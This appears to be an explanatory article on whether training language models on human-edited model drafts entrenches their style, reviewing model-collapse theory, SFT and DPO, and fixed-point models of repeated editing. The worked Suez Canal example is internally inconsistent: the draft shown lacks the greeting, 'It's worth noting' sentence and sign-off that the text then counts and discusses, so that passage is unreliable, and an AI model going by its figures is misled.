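# Self-reinforcing model style from training on human-edited model drafts

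## How edited model drafts become training data

Large language models learn to write from examples. Developers often get these examples by having a model write a first version and a person correct it. The corrected text, an *edited draft*, usually takes less work to produce than text written from scratch, and it records what the person thought the model got wrong. It also contains a lot of the model's own prose. If a model learns from edited drafts and then writes the next batch for people to edit, its habits of phrasing, length and framing might grow stronger with each round, or the accumulated corrections might gradually remove them.

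Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened, and the model drafts this:

The Suez Canal officially opened in 1859, a turning point for global trade. It connects the Mediterranean Sea to the Red Sea, so ships can avoid the long journey around Africa. It remains one of the busiest waterways in the world.

The draft says the canal opened in 1859, which is when the digging began, so an editor changes the year to 1869. The editor also deletes the sentence that starts "It's worth noting" and leaves the rest alone. Models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, but we count whole words here for simplicity. The draft had 57 words, and the editor changed or deleted 17 of them, or 30%. Sixteen of those 17 were deletions, which leave nothing behind in the finished text. The model therefore wrote 40 of the 41 words that remain, including the greeting, the "pivotal moment" and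 the sign-off.

*Beemo* (2024), a benchmark of model responses revised by expert editors, recommended that its editors change between 20% and 40% of each response.

The loop around such an edit has four steps. First, a model receives a prompt and writes a draft. Second, a person reads the draft and changes whatever needs changing. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, count an untouched draft as an "empty edit" and keep it in the data. Third, the developer trains a model on the results. Fourth, that model writes the next drafts for people to edit. One pass through these steps is a *round*, or *generation*.

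Training rounds can be slow or fast. Meta used six rounds to prepare its Llama 3 models, with a step in which annotators improved the better of two responses, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes a cycle that can give users a new version of the model every five hours. Cursor's method is related to training on edited drafts, but it converts users' reactions into reward scores and does not train the model to reproduce text that users have edited.

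### Why developers collect edits

Developers train on edited drafts partly to save money. Misra and colleagues note that the usual alternatives, paying annotators to write full answers or to compare pairs of them, are expensive. At the company Baichuan, annotators ranked several model responses and edited the best one if it was still inadequate. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024) presents this procedure in the context of limits on cost, time and personnel.

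Edits also accumulate without anyone paying for them. A person who asks a writing assistant for an email will fix the draft before sending it, and Misra and colleagues argue that such edits should be of reasonable quality because the user has a stake in the result. In some clinics, software listens to a consultation and drafts a note, which the clinician must review before it enters the patient's record. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) drew on 30,000 such encounters from one product. In programming, GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train its models on interaction data from individual users of its Copilot assistant who do not opt out, including outputs that they "accepted or modified". The announcement does not specify a training method, so it shows little beyond GitHub's interest in the data.

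Editing drafts is popular, but it is not settled whether it is faster than starting from scratch. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) recounts the practice's long history in machine translation, where researchers valued it for both speed and quality. Recent measurements with language models disagree. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) reports that experts who received the model's suggested codes for news events finished 25% sooner. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found no time savings, although the assisted annotators also had to spend time rating each suggestion. Both studies concern labels rather than prose, so neither settles how long it takes to edit a paragraph.

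The search for improvements that take little work also affects which drafts people edit. For *HelpSteer3*, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 14,461 model responses for editing. They left out responses that most annotators judged perfect, since there was nothing to improve, and those that most judged unhelpful, since someone would have to rewrite them entirely. This is a sensible way to spend an annotation budget, but it keeps drafts out of the data if an editor would have replaced every sentence. In the general-purpose part of the dataset, editing changed the average response length only from about 1,715 characters to 1,749. Individual responses grew or shrank by much more than that, but on average the editors kept to the length of the model's drafts. Code responses, however, grew by some 780 characters, probably because editors added comments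 and handled cases that the model had missed.

### What the model trains on

Here, *style* means the regularities of phrasing, length, layout and framing that do not depend on the content of a particular answer. Baumler and colleagues explain that researchers measure it by counting features such as function words, or by training a separate program to place texts by the same author close together regardless of subject. *Residual style* is the part of the model's style that these methods can still detect after a person has edited the draft. Style and content sometimes overlap. Jeong and colleagues class a switch from bullet points to paragraphs as a change that does not affect the clinical content, but they observe that shortening a note, or making it sound less confident, can be a matter of personal taste and still alter that content.

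Training on edited drafts is part of *post-training*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines post-training as everything that follows the initial large-scale training, which mostly uses text from the web. Two post-training methods are most relevant to edited drafts.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) uses the edited text alone. The developer adjusts the model to make each token of the edited text more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The calculation covers only the response and doesn't record who wrote which token. In the Suez example, "Great question!" is as much a part of the target as the corrected year. But an unexpected token changes the model more than one it already gives a high probability, which changes it very little. So even though the model wrote 40 of the 41 words, its own style isn't necessarily 40/41 of what it learns.

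*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the draft as well. It needs *preference pairs*, which are two responses to the same prompt with one marked as better. An edit supplies such a pair without extra work, with the edited text as the better response and the original draft as the worse. DPO then raises the probability of the better text relative to the worse one, measured against a *reference model*, typically the model before this stage of training. It needs no separate model to score responses and, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) emphasises, no reinforcement learning. Any text the two responses share before their first difference cancels out of the comparison. Both versions of the Suez answer begin with the same eight words, so this pair doesn't train the model to use "Great question!" more or less often.

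Which training method suits an edit depends on how the edit is interpreted. Misra and colleagues point out that a user may improve a draft only partly, in which case SFT trains the model to imitate a mediocre text, while a preference pair requires only that the new version be better than the old. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023) describes a method that rests on a much stronger assumption. It lowers the probability of words the user removed and raises the probability of words the user added, but it also raises the probability of words the user left alone, as if the user had approved them. An editor who leaves a phrase unchanged may like it, but may equally have missed it or been short of time.

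Developers also filter edits before training, which can restore the model's style. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes in their corpus contained at least one change that the model's input did not support, such as a test result that only the clinician knew. A model trained on those additions learns to make things up, so they undo the unsupported edits first. A stricter version also undoes "personal" edits, which are mostly preferences about layout, abbreviation and ordering. Undoing an edit restores the model's wording. There is a reasonable case for this, since one doctor's preference for bullet points should not determine the format of everyone's notes. But it makes the style of the training text more like the draft's, and the software that tagged the edits agreed with experts about which were personal in only 13 of 25 cases.

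An edited draft is hard to classify as synthetic or human-written. *Synthetic data* is training data written by a model. A training set is *partly synthetic* if it mixes model-written and human-written text, either across documents or, as with edited drafts, within a single document. The classification matters because of research on *model collapse*, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose rare content and drift away from human text.

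### Three claims, and what would count as growth

The worry that edited drafts entrench a model's style is really a chain of three claims, each of which could be false while the others hold:

1. The model's style survives editing.
2. Training picks up what survives.
3. The next drafts carry more of that style than the last ones did.

Testing whether a model's style survives editing requires only people and drafts. Baumler and colleagues found that their participants' edited texts stayed closer in style to model output than to the participants' own writing. To test whether a model learns that style from edited drafts, researchers need to compare a model trained on them with one trained on text that people wrote unaided. Wang and colleagues found an extreme case of a model learning what editors had left alone. They trained a model to edit text, and in a substantial fraction of cases it returned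 the original unchanged. They suspect that copying was an easy way to satisfy a token-by-token objective, because human editors preserve most of a draft's opening tokens. However, their model was given an original text that it could copy, unlike a model that drafts from a prompt.

The claim about the next drafts is the hardest to test, because it requires at least two rounds. It is also the easiest to misunderstand, because people may mean either *persistence*, where the style stays, or *reinforcement*, where it grows. Suppose "I hope this helps!" closes 40 of every 100 drafts. If editors never touch it and each new model uses it exactly as often as its training text does, the count stays at 40 in every later round, which is persistence. Someone may reasonably find the phrase irritating, but it isn't becoming more common. With reinforcement, the count would rise to 50 and then 60. If editors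 instead remove the phrase from a quarter of the drafts that contain it and never add it elsewhere, the count falls to 30 in the next round and to 22 or 23 in the one after. Under light editing alone, then, a habit declines slowly. It spreads only if something in the training or the drafting pushes the phrase above its frequency in the training text.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a simple example of how this can happen. It imagines a dataset of photographs of healthcare workers in which two thirds are labeled as nurses and nothing visible distinguishes nurses from doctors. If a model trained on this data picks labels at random in those proportions, it will label two thirds of new photographs as nurses, and adding them to the dataset will leave the proportions unchanged. If the model instead always picks the likeliest label, it will label every new photograph as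 a nurse, and the share of nurses in the dataset will grow with each round. Similarly, a language model that always chose its most probable closing line would end every draft with "I hope this helps!" if that were the most common closing line in its training data.

A model's style could plausibly fade over repeated rounds of training instead of becoming entrenched, because each round brings new human corrections and editors presumably correct what bothers them most. Jeong and colleagues found that models learn from edits, but their study gives only limited support for style fading under light editing. After SFT on edited hospital summaries, the smallest of their three models rose from 0.229 to 0.359 on a measure of how well its clinical terms matched those in clinician-written summaries, although its output also became less faithful to the patient's records. This measure covers medical terms,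 not style. The edits were also simulated by another model, which was instructed to bring each draft into line with a clinician's summary, first in content and then in style.

Misra and colleagues build a more general form of this optimism into their theory. They assume that users turn a worse text into a better one more often than the reverse, by a margin that depends on how much better it is, and that any draft has some chance of becoming the best answer in a single edit. If these assumptions held and each new model faithfully reproduced the edited text, repeated rounds would move the drafts towards what users want, even if each edit were light. The speed would depend on the feature. A wrong date might disappear in a round or two, but a greeting that nobody minds enough to delete could last a very long time.

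Taori and Hashimoto derive a limit on how much bias can grow through this kind of feedback. In their model, each round adds *m* fresh human examples and *k* machine-labelled ones to the existing data. If training introduces an error of at most δ in the bias they track, the total distortion never exceeds δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*, no matter how many rounds follow. This limit is 2δ when human and machine examples are equal in number, and 10δ when one example in ten is human. The limit is reassuring if *m* is not too small relative to *k*, but it assumes human examples from people who never saw the model's answer. It is hard to say what *m* should be for the Suez paragraph, which has one human word and one missing sentence.

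## What model-collapse theory says about partly synthetic data

Much of the research on model collapse starts from the concern that, as people publish more text from language models and developers train new models on web text, each generation will learn partly from its predecessors. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines collapse as the degeneration that follows. In *early* collapse, a model loses rare content, the "tails" of the original distribution. In *late* collapse, its output looks little like the original and often varies much less.

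"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" traces collapse to three kinds of error. A finite training set can omit rare things by chance. A model may be too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps. And the training procedure may not find the best fit the model could achieve. The first error is the main one, and it causes collapse even when the model and the training procedure are perfect.

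### How variety shrinks

Suppose the lengths of human-written answers follow a bell curve, or *Gaussian*, with a mean of 200 words and a variance of 2,500 (a standard deviation of 50 words). A developer estimates the mean and variance from 100 answers, and these two numbers make up the "model". The developer then generates 100 new lengths from it, fits the next model to those alone, and repeats the process.

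The values in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so they are less spread out than the distribution they came from. If the developer computes the variance of *n* values by dividing by *n*, the result is on average (1 − 1/*n*) times the variance of that distribution. With 100 answers per round, the expected variance falls from 2,500 to 2,475 in the first round and to about 2,450 in the second, and it drops below half its original value after 69 rounds. With 10 answers per round, it drops below half after seven rounds.

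Statisticians usually divide by *n* − 1 to remove this bias. Shumailov and colleagues use that corrected estimate in their theorem, and the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because each round's error multiplies the variance. If the variance rises by half in one round and falls by half in the next, it ends at 75% of where it began. A few runs with growing variance keep the average variance at 2,500, while the typical run still loses about 1% per round. The mean also drifts, since each round adds a new sampling error and nothing pulls the mean back to 200.

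Phrases can disappear in the same way. A phrase that occurs in 1 of every 500 answers has an 82% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, and a model that only copies the frequencies in its sample will then never write it again. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) work this out for a simple language model that predicts the next token in a fixed context. In their "fully synthetic" case, where each model learns only from the previous one, the expected chance that two random outputs differ is multiplied by exactly (1 − 1/*n*) each round, where *n* is the sample size, and eventually only one token is left.

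Which token survives is random, and each token's chance of surviving equals its starting frequency. If "I hope this helps!" closes 40% of drafts, it has a 40% chance of ending up in all of them and a 60% chance of vanishing, so its average frequency across many runs stays at 40%. Finite sampling therefore destroys variety without systematically favouring a model's habits, and it can't by itself explain why a habit would reliably grow. The loss of variety is also slow when there is plenty of data. With 10,000 relevant examples per round, six rounds would remove about 0.06% of the variety, although Seddik and colleagues note that an unusual context may have very few examples even in a large dataset.

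The settings people use to generate text have a stronger effect. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that common settings are designed to cut off or thin out the tail. One is a low *temperature*, which makes likely tokens even likelier. If a closing line has a probability of 40% and two alternatives have 30% each, halving the temperature from its usual value raises the first line's probability to 47%. Unlike sampling noise, this effect works in the same direction every round.

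### What retained human text does

The theorems of Shumailov and colleagues assume *replacement*, in which each round's data replaces all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares this with *accumulation*, in which developers keep the original data and add each new batch to it.

Their mathematical result is for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. The first model learns from *T* real examples whose labels contain random noise of variance σ². Each later model learns from labels that its predecessor produced, with fresh noise added. Under replacement, the expected error after *t* rounds is *t* × σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1), so it grows without limit. Under accumulation, the multiplier *t* is replaced by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The batch from round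 *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the pool, so the effect of its noise on the fit is scaled by 1/*i*, and its contribution to the squared error by 1/*i*².

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, with a training set as large as the accumulated pool but written entirely by the latest model. There the error grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Setting the first round's error to 1, the three cases compare as follows:

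| Rounds | Replacement | Growing, fully synthetic set | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Adding more data slows the degradation, but stopping it requires keeping the older data. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, still observed slow degradation when data accumulated but each model trained on only a fixed-size subset of the growing pool.

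A model can lose some features even if its average error is limited. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on an accumulating set of face pictures, the models kept broad variation such as gender but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. A language model could lose unusual phrasing in the same way, with little change in its average error.

Seddik and colleagues study a different mixture, their "partially synthetic" case. Every model trains on the same *N* real examples plus *n* examples from the latest model. The real examples limit how far later models can move from the first model, however many rounds follow. The researchers calculate that, to keep that distance below a chosen ε, *n* should be no larger than roughly the logarithm of *N*ε/*s*, where *s* is the vocabulary size. They conclude that there should be exponentially less synthetic data than real data.

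Taken literally, this condition is very strict. With a million real examples, a vocabulary of 100 tokens and an ε of 0.1, their bound guarantees the result for only about seven synthetic examples. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and a simpler argument gives a much higher limit. Each new model is a weighted average of the first model and the latest synthetic sample. Their distance measure is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which cannot exceed 2, so a synthetic share of 5% can move the model by at most 0.1. About 50,000 synthetic examples would therefore be safe. Their calculation is a poor guide to how much synthetic data a developer can use, though the anchoring effect is real.

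### The pessimistic result

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about a single round of training. It also uses linear regression, with a fraction *p* of the examples synthetic and the rest real. "Synthetic" here means drawn from any distribution that differs from the real one. As the dataset grows relative to the number of input variables, the usual sources of error fade, but an error of about *p*² × tr Δ remains, where tr Δ measures the squared gap between the rule behind the real labels and the rule behind the synthetic ones.

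The extra term arises because the learner doesn't distinguish synthetic examples from real ones, so it fits a compromise that lies a fraction *p* of the way from the real rule to the synthetic one. More data in the same proportions only brings the fit closer to that compromise. Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem either, unless their weight shrinks towards zero.

According to the paper, even 1% synthetic data can cause "strong" collapse, meaning that performance stops improving with more data. The remaining error can still be too small to notice. At 1% synthetic data, it is one ten-thousandth of the squared gap, compared with 64% of the squared gap at 80% synthetic data. When the gap is substantial, the harm tends to be greater for larger models, although the theory predicts that this can reverse once a model is large enough relative to its dataset.

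In *A Tale of Tails*, unlike in *Strong Model Collapse*, even a small share of clean data eventually restores the benefits of scale, after a plateau that lasts longer when the share is smaller. The results differ because the papers assume different flaws in the synthetic data. In *A Tale of Tails*, the synthetic examples are correct but omit rare cases, which real examples can supply. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic examples conflict with the real ones by giving different answers to the same inputs. A model that ends too many answers with the same line is closer to the second case, because human examples have to outweigh the habit rather than supply something missing.

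Experiments with real text also suggest that the proportion of synthetic data matters a great deal. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on mixtures of human documents and documents written by another model. They measured its *perplexity*, or how poorly it predicted unseen text, on collections from 22 sources. For the first eleven, average perplexity rose from 20.99 with only human documents to 22.06 with a quarter synthetic, 23.48 with half, 27.60 with three quarters and 51.93 with no human documents at all. Removing the last quarter of human documents thus did far more harm than removing the first, and choosing the synthetic documents that most resembled human ones did not make up for the loss.

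### Disagreement over what counts as collapse

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have exaggerated the threat, partly because researchers use "model collapse" to mean different things. It reviews 28 publications and finds eight definitions. Three require average error to rise, whether by any amount, catastrophically or without limit. Four concern changes in the output: rare content disappears, distinct types of output merge, the output loses all variety, or content appears that the original data would never contain. The eighth concerns how performance improves with more data.

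The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. In one experiment with an image model, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped increasing. Schaeffer and colleagues note that even in the Gaussian theorem, the expected distance from the original grows without limit because the mean wanders, and that the shrinking variance is a separate effect.

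They also object to the assumptions behind the most alarming results. Existing web text remains available after a model is trained, so pure replacement poorly describes how developers collect it. Total collapse can also take an enormous number of rounds. In the simple sampling model, the expected number is proportional to the size of the dataset times its *entropy*, a measure of its variety. They still expect models to lose some rare content but consider runaway error unlikely.

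These objections are persuasive for web-scale pre-training, which Schaeffer and colleagues set out to assess, but weaker for edited drafts. A developer could easily replace the data each time, fine-tuning each model on only the latest batch of edits. However, the developer would normally start from a model pre-trained on a great deal of human text, which the simple theorems leave out. For style, the loss of less common ways of writing is also a more useful definition of collapse than unlimited error. Opening every answer with "Great question!" might barely change average error, since the phrase is a few tokens among hundreds.

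### Is an edited draft partly synthetic?

The reassuring theorems about partly synthetic data assume that the human examples are a fair sample of human writing, collected without reference to the model's output. Edited drafts mix human and model words, but a certain percentage of human words isn't enough to meet this assumption, because the edits depend on the draft. An editor decides whether to change each sentence the model wrote, and would have edited a different draft differently.

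Two hypothetical training sets each contain 1,000 answers of 100 words. In the first, people wrote 200 of the answers from scratch and a model wrote the other 800. In the second, a model drafted all 1,000 and editors replaced 20 words in each. Both sets contain 20,000 human words. In this example, the model ends 40% of its answers with "I hope this helps!", while people writing unaided end 5% of theirs that way.

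In the mixed set, the phrase ends 320 model answers and about 10 human ones, or 33% of the total. If each new model reproduces its training data and people write another 200 answers from scratch in every round, the frequency falls to about 27%, then 23%, and eventually 5%. The human answers lower it even if no one notices the phrase.

The phrase's frequency in the edited drafts could be almost anything. If the 20 words that editors change are dates and names, the phrase stays at 40%. If they dislike the phrase and always delete it, it disappears at once. The result depends on which words the editors change, and the 20% figure measures only how many. The editors also react only to what the model wrote. A person starting from scratch might answer with a single blunt sentence or begin with an anecdote, but an editor correcting a polished three-paragraph draft will probably do neither.

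Seddik and colleagues analyze one context at a time. In an edited dataset, the text might be almost entirely human after "the canal opened in" and entirely synthetic at the end of an answer. Human text anchors the model only in contexts where editors intervene. Even there, the words they insert are not a random sample of human writing, since they appear mainly where the model wrote something objectionable. Seddik and colleagues' guarantee for partly synthetic data therefore doesn't apply to edited drafts unless the developer also keeps a separate set of human-written documents.

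The theory also doesn't prove that training on edited drafts must lead to collapse. When the training data is fully synthetic, variety disappears permanently because a lost phrase can't return. Editors can reintroduce lost phrases, and if they sometimes add alternatives in every context, no single phrase can permanently replace the others. But if they only correct facts, the same argument for permanent loss still applies to greetings, transitions and sign-offs.

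The accumulation result transfers only in part. Its upper limit on error depends on each round's errors being independent and averaging zero, so that they tend to cancel. Suppose instead that a developer's sampling method makes every batch of drafts longer than the model's training data by a small amount *b*, and that editors leave length alone, as the *HelpSteer3* editors did on average. In the same linear setting, the total shift is *b* × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*t*), which reaches 1.93*b* after 10 rounds and 4.19*b* after 100, and has no upper limit. Accumulation still helps because this growth is very slow, but it no longer guarantees that the shift stays bounded. Editors who consistently shortened the drafts would push the total the other way.

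Gerstgrasser and colleagues measure how far later models move from the source of the first batch, which in their analysis is real data. If the first batch instead consists of edited drafts, staying close to its source means staying close to the edited style of the first model. The theorem could then hold while that style persisted indefinitely.

The pessimistic result extends more easily to edited drafts, because it counts any text that differs from the real distribution as synthetic. By that definition, edited drafts are 100% synthetic but closer to human writing than raw drafts are. If editing closes a fraction *r* of the gap, the remaining error is (1 − *r*)² times the original squared gap. The set with 20% human documents leaves 0.8², or 64%, of the squared gap. Editing 20% of the words gives the same result only if those edits close 20% of the gap. Edits to dates might close none of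 the gap in style, while well-chosen edits might close half of it and leave 25% of the squared gap.

An edit's dependence on the draft can be an advantage. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin et al., 2025) analyses training on synthetic data by analogy with *boosting*, a technique that combines many weak sources of information into an accurate model by concentrating on its mistakes. In its experiments, directing labelling effort to the hardest examples improved performance. Editors do something similar when they fix a draft's worst sentence first, but a mildly repetitive style may not look like a mistake in any single answer.

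### The mirror case: human text edited by a model

Zhu and colleagues give the closest theoretical treatment of mixing within documents, but they study the reverse case, in which a model alters a little of a human text. Their method, ToEdit, uses Llama-3-8B to calculate the probability of each token given the tokens before it. If that probability is at least 0.99, ToEdit draws a new token from the model's eight most likely options. It keeps all other human tokens.

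This is very light editing. If the model draws replacements for tokens with a probability of 0.99 at the usual temperature, fewer than 1 in 100 draws would change the token. In the biomedical text that Zhu and colleagues examined, about 27% of tokens had a probability of 0.9 or more, so under 0.3% of the text would change.

The theoretical analysis again uses linear regression. The first dataset contains real labels, and in each round the current model replaces some of them. The error never exceeds 2σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1), which is twice the error of the first round, however many rounds follow. The proof assumes that the model edits each position at most once. A tighter version also assumes that the amount of editing shrinks by a constant factor every round.

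Schaeffer and colleagues criticise the assumption of shrinking edits. The assumption keeps the total number of edits finite, so each model trains mostly on real data. In Zhu and colleagues' supporting language experiment, the rate of editing declined only slightly. The simpler limit does not depend on this assumption, but it still requires that each position change at most once, so the edits must also eventually run out.

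In practice, ToEdit produced small gains. Zhu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch, and it averaged 33.11 across eight tasks with edited text, against 32.75 with the original. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on six edited datasets improved its averages by 0.25 to 0.47 points. The largest gain, about 2.3 points, came from further training of the smaller model on financial text. These comparisons show that very light editing by a model didn't make human text worse for training, but they cover only one round of training, so they don't test a limit over many rounds.

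One of their checks is more informative about edited drafts. When they replaced tokens that the model considered unlikely, with a probability of 0.1 or less, the average score on biomedical tasks was 35.72, compared with 38.69 when they replaced near-certain tokens. Much of the value of human text seems to come from its unlikely tokens. In an edited draft, the model has written most of the text, so unlikely tokens come mainly from the editor's changes.

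If the roles in Zhu and colleagues' theorem were swapped, so that humans lightly edited model text, the theorem would limit how far the text could move from the model's original writing. It would therefore not show that light human editing keeps model text safe. The limit that is reassuring in their setting would be a reason to expect the model's style to persist.

ToEdit also differs in keeping the same documents from round to round, so a human sentence that the model leaves alone survives word for word. In the loop with edited drafts, each new model writes its drafts from scratch, and an editor's correction survives only if the model learned from it. Editing each position "at most once" has no equivalent in this loop, because every position is new in each round. Proving any guarantee for it would require an edit kernel, which describes how editors respond to each possible draft, and then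 finding the fixed point to which repeated editing and retraining lead.

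## A mathematical model of repeated editing and retraining

Misra and colleagues write the *edit kernel* as *q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*), the probability that a user who asked for *x* and received the draft *y* turns it into *y*′. For an empty edit, *y*′ equals *y*.

For a single feature, the kernel has two parameters. Suppose editors delete "I hope this helps!" from 18% of the drafts that end with it (the *removal rate*) and add it to 2% of the drafts that don't (the *insertion rate*). If 60% of drafts end with the line, 49.2% of all drafts keep it and 0.8% gain it, so 50% of the edited texts end with it.

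### What one pass of editing guarantees

Misra and colleagues' assumption that users improve texts more often than they worsen them takes an exact form in the *balance equation*. It refers to the users' optimum, π\*, which is the mix of responses that an ideal model would produce. For any two responses *y* and *y*′,

*q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) / *q*(*y* | *x*, *y*′) = π\*(*y*′ | *x*) / π\*(*y* | *x*).

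If an ideal model would write *y*′ nine times as often as *y*, then users are nine times as likely to turn *y* into *y*′ as to turn *y*′ into *y*. The sign-off editors' rates of 18% and 2% satisfy this equation if the ideal model would use the line in 10% of its answers.

Their other assumption is that a single edit reaches the best response with probability at least γ. From the two assumptions they derive Lemma 1, that one pass of editing multiplies the distance between the drafts and the optimum by at most 1 − γ. They measure distance as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For a single feature, this is the difference between two frequencies.

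The proof relies on the fact that editing leaves the optimum unchanged. In 1,000 ideal answers, editors would delete the sign-off from 18 of the 100 that have it and add it to 18 of the 900 that don't, so the total stays at 100. When editors revise these ideal answers and any other set of drafts, they turn at least a share γ of the texts in each set into the same best response, so at most 1 − γ can still differ.

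In the sign-off example, the best response leaves out the sign-off line. A draft with the line has an 18% chance of losing it, and a draft without the line has a 98% chance of staying that way, so γ is 0.18. The drafts start 50 percentage points from the optimum. After one pass the gap is 40 points, compared with the lemma's upper bound of 41.

The lemma is much less useful for whole texts, because it requires an edit to produce exactly the best response. Suppose a draft has ten such habits and editors remove each one independently with probability 18%. The chance that one edit removes all ten is about 1 in 28 million. The lemma then guarantees almost no improvement, even though each habit declines as fast as before. It therefore makes more sense to analyse style one feature at a time.

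Misra and colleagues show that their assumptions are compatible by constructing an example in which every draft leads to the same probabilities for the final text. The editor in effect ignores the draft, and a single pass reaches the optimum. This editor does the opposite of light editing, but the sign-off example shows that light editing can also satisfy the assumptions.

### One feature over many rounds

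The following model extends the sign-off example to repeated rounds. It is an illustration with invented rates, not a published result. Let *p* be the share of drafts with a feature, *r* the removal rate and *a* the insertion rate. If each new model uses the feature exactly as often as the edited texts do, its frequency in the next round is

(1 − *r*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*).

The frequency stops changing when removals and additions cancel out, which happens at the *fixed point* *a*/(*a* + *r*). Each round multiplies the distance from that point by 1 − *a* − *r*. Here are three hypothetical groups of editors, all starting with a feature in 60% of drafts:

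| | Selective editors | Light editors | Heavy editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal rate | 18% | 3% | 30% |
| Insertion rate | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Drafts where they change the feature, round 1 | 11.6% | 2.6% | 26% |
| Frequency after 1 round | 50% | 59% | 50% |
| After 2 rounds | 42% | 58.1% | 45% |
| After 3 rounds | 35.6% | 57.1% | 42.5% |
| After 10 rounds | 15.4% | 52% | 40% |
| Fixed point | 10% | 40% | 40% |

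More editing brings the feature to its fixed point faster, but the ratio of the two rates determines where that point is. The heavy editors change the feature in more than twice as many drafts as the selective editors do, yet they end up with four times as much of it. This could happen with a feature such as bullet points if some editors add them and others remove them. The light editors have the same fixed point as the heavy editors but need 13 or 14 rounds to get halfway there.

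The fixed point need not match how people write on their own. People writing unaided might use the sign-off in 5% of answers, but editing leads to that frequency only if editors remove the line at 19 times the rate they add it.

The same average removal rate can also have different long-term effects, depending on whether editors delete the line more often from some kinds of answers than others. If drafts reach editors at random, it makes no difference whether every editor deletes the line 18% of the time or 18% of editors always delete it. Suppose instead that 18% of questions are medical, and that editors always delete the line from medical answers and never from others. With no insertions, its overall frequency falls from 60% to 49.2% in the first round, just as it would if the deletions were spread evenly. In the second round, evenly spread deletions reduce it to 40.3%. When the deletions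 are all in medical answers, a model that learns the distinction stops using the line there and uses it as often as before in other answers, so the frequency stays at 49.2%.

Imperfect learning slows this process but doesn't necessarily change where it ends. If each new model moves only halfway to the frequency in the edited text, the effect is the same as halving both rates. In the first round, the selective editors would then bring the feature from 60% down to 55% instead of 50%, but the fixed point would still be 10%.

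### Why repeating the lemma is an extrapolation

If one pass of editing multiplies the distance by at most 1 − γ, then *t* passes with the same kernel multiply it by at most (1 − γ)^*t*. Misra and colleagues observe that applying the same kernel repeatedly approaches a fixed point. These results describe repeated retraining only if each model reproduces the edited text accurately, editors keep behaving in the same way, and the optimum stays where it is.

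The last condition depends on the reference model, which wrote the original drafts, because Misra and colleagues define the optimum relative to that model. They multiply the reference model's probability for each response by exp(−*c*/β), where *c* is the expected amount of editing the response needs and β controls how close the optimum stays to the reference model. They then rescale the results to add up to 1.

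If editors never touch the sign-off, it adds nothing to *c*. If the reference model uses it in 60% of answers, the "optimum" does too. A model can move closer to this optimum and keep its style, so getting closer doesn't show that its output has become more like human writing.

The optimum also moves if the developer treats each new model as the next reference. Suppose the original model uses the line in 60% of answers and the cost of editing it out lowers the optimum to 10%. If a model that has reached 10% becomes the new reference, and *c* and β stay the same, the new optimum is about 0.8%. But the same editors' removal and insertion rates still lead to 10%, so the balance equation can't hold for both targets. The lemma can therefore extend over many rounds only if the original reference model continues to set the target.

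### When selection makes a feature grow

Editing alone makes a feature more common only when editors add it to more drafts than they remove it from. But the drafts may already contain more of the feature than the model's training text did, because of sampling, selection or reward. The *amplification factor*, *A*, is how much these multiply the feature's frequency in one round, apart from editing.

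For a rare feature that editors hardly ever add, the next frequency is about *A*(1 − *r*)*p*. The feature becomes more common if *A*(1 − *r*) is greater than 1, which means the removal rate *r* is below 1 − 1/*A*. This break-even rate is 16.7% when *A* is 1.2 and 33.3% when *A* is 1.5.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the editing needed to offset a low sampling temperature. In the earlier example, halving the temperature raised the frequency of a closing line from 40% to 47%, so *A* was about 1.18. Editors would have to delete the line from 15% of the drafts containing it to keep it at 40%. A low temperature makes options that are already unlikely in their context even rarer (their *A* is below 1), whereas human preferences can make a rare option more common.

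*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of selection. In its model, a person sees *K* outputs and picks one, and is more likely to pick an output with a higher *reward*, a number representing how much people like it. The next model learns only from the outputs people picked. Selection multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends on its reward and the rewards of the outputs it competes with, and that is always less than *K*.

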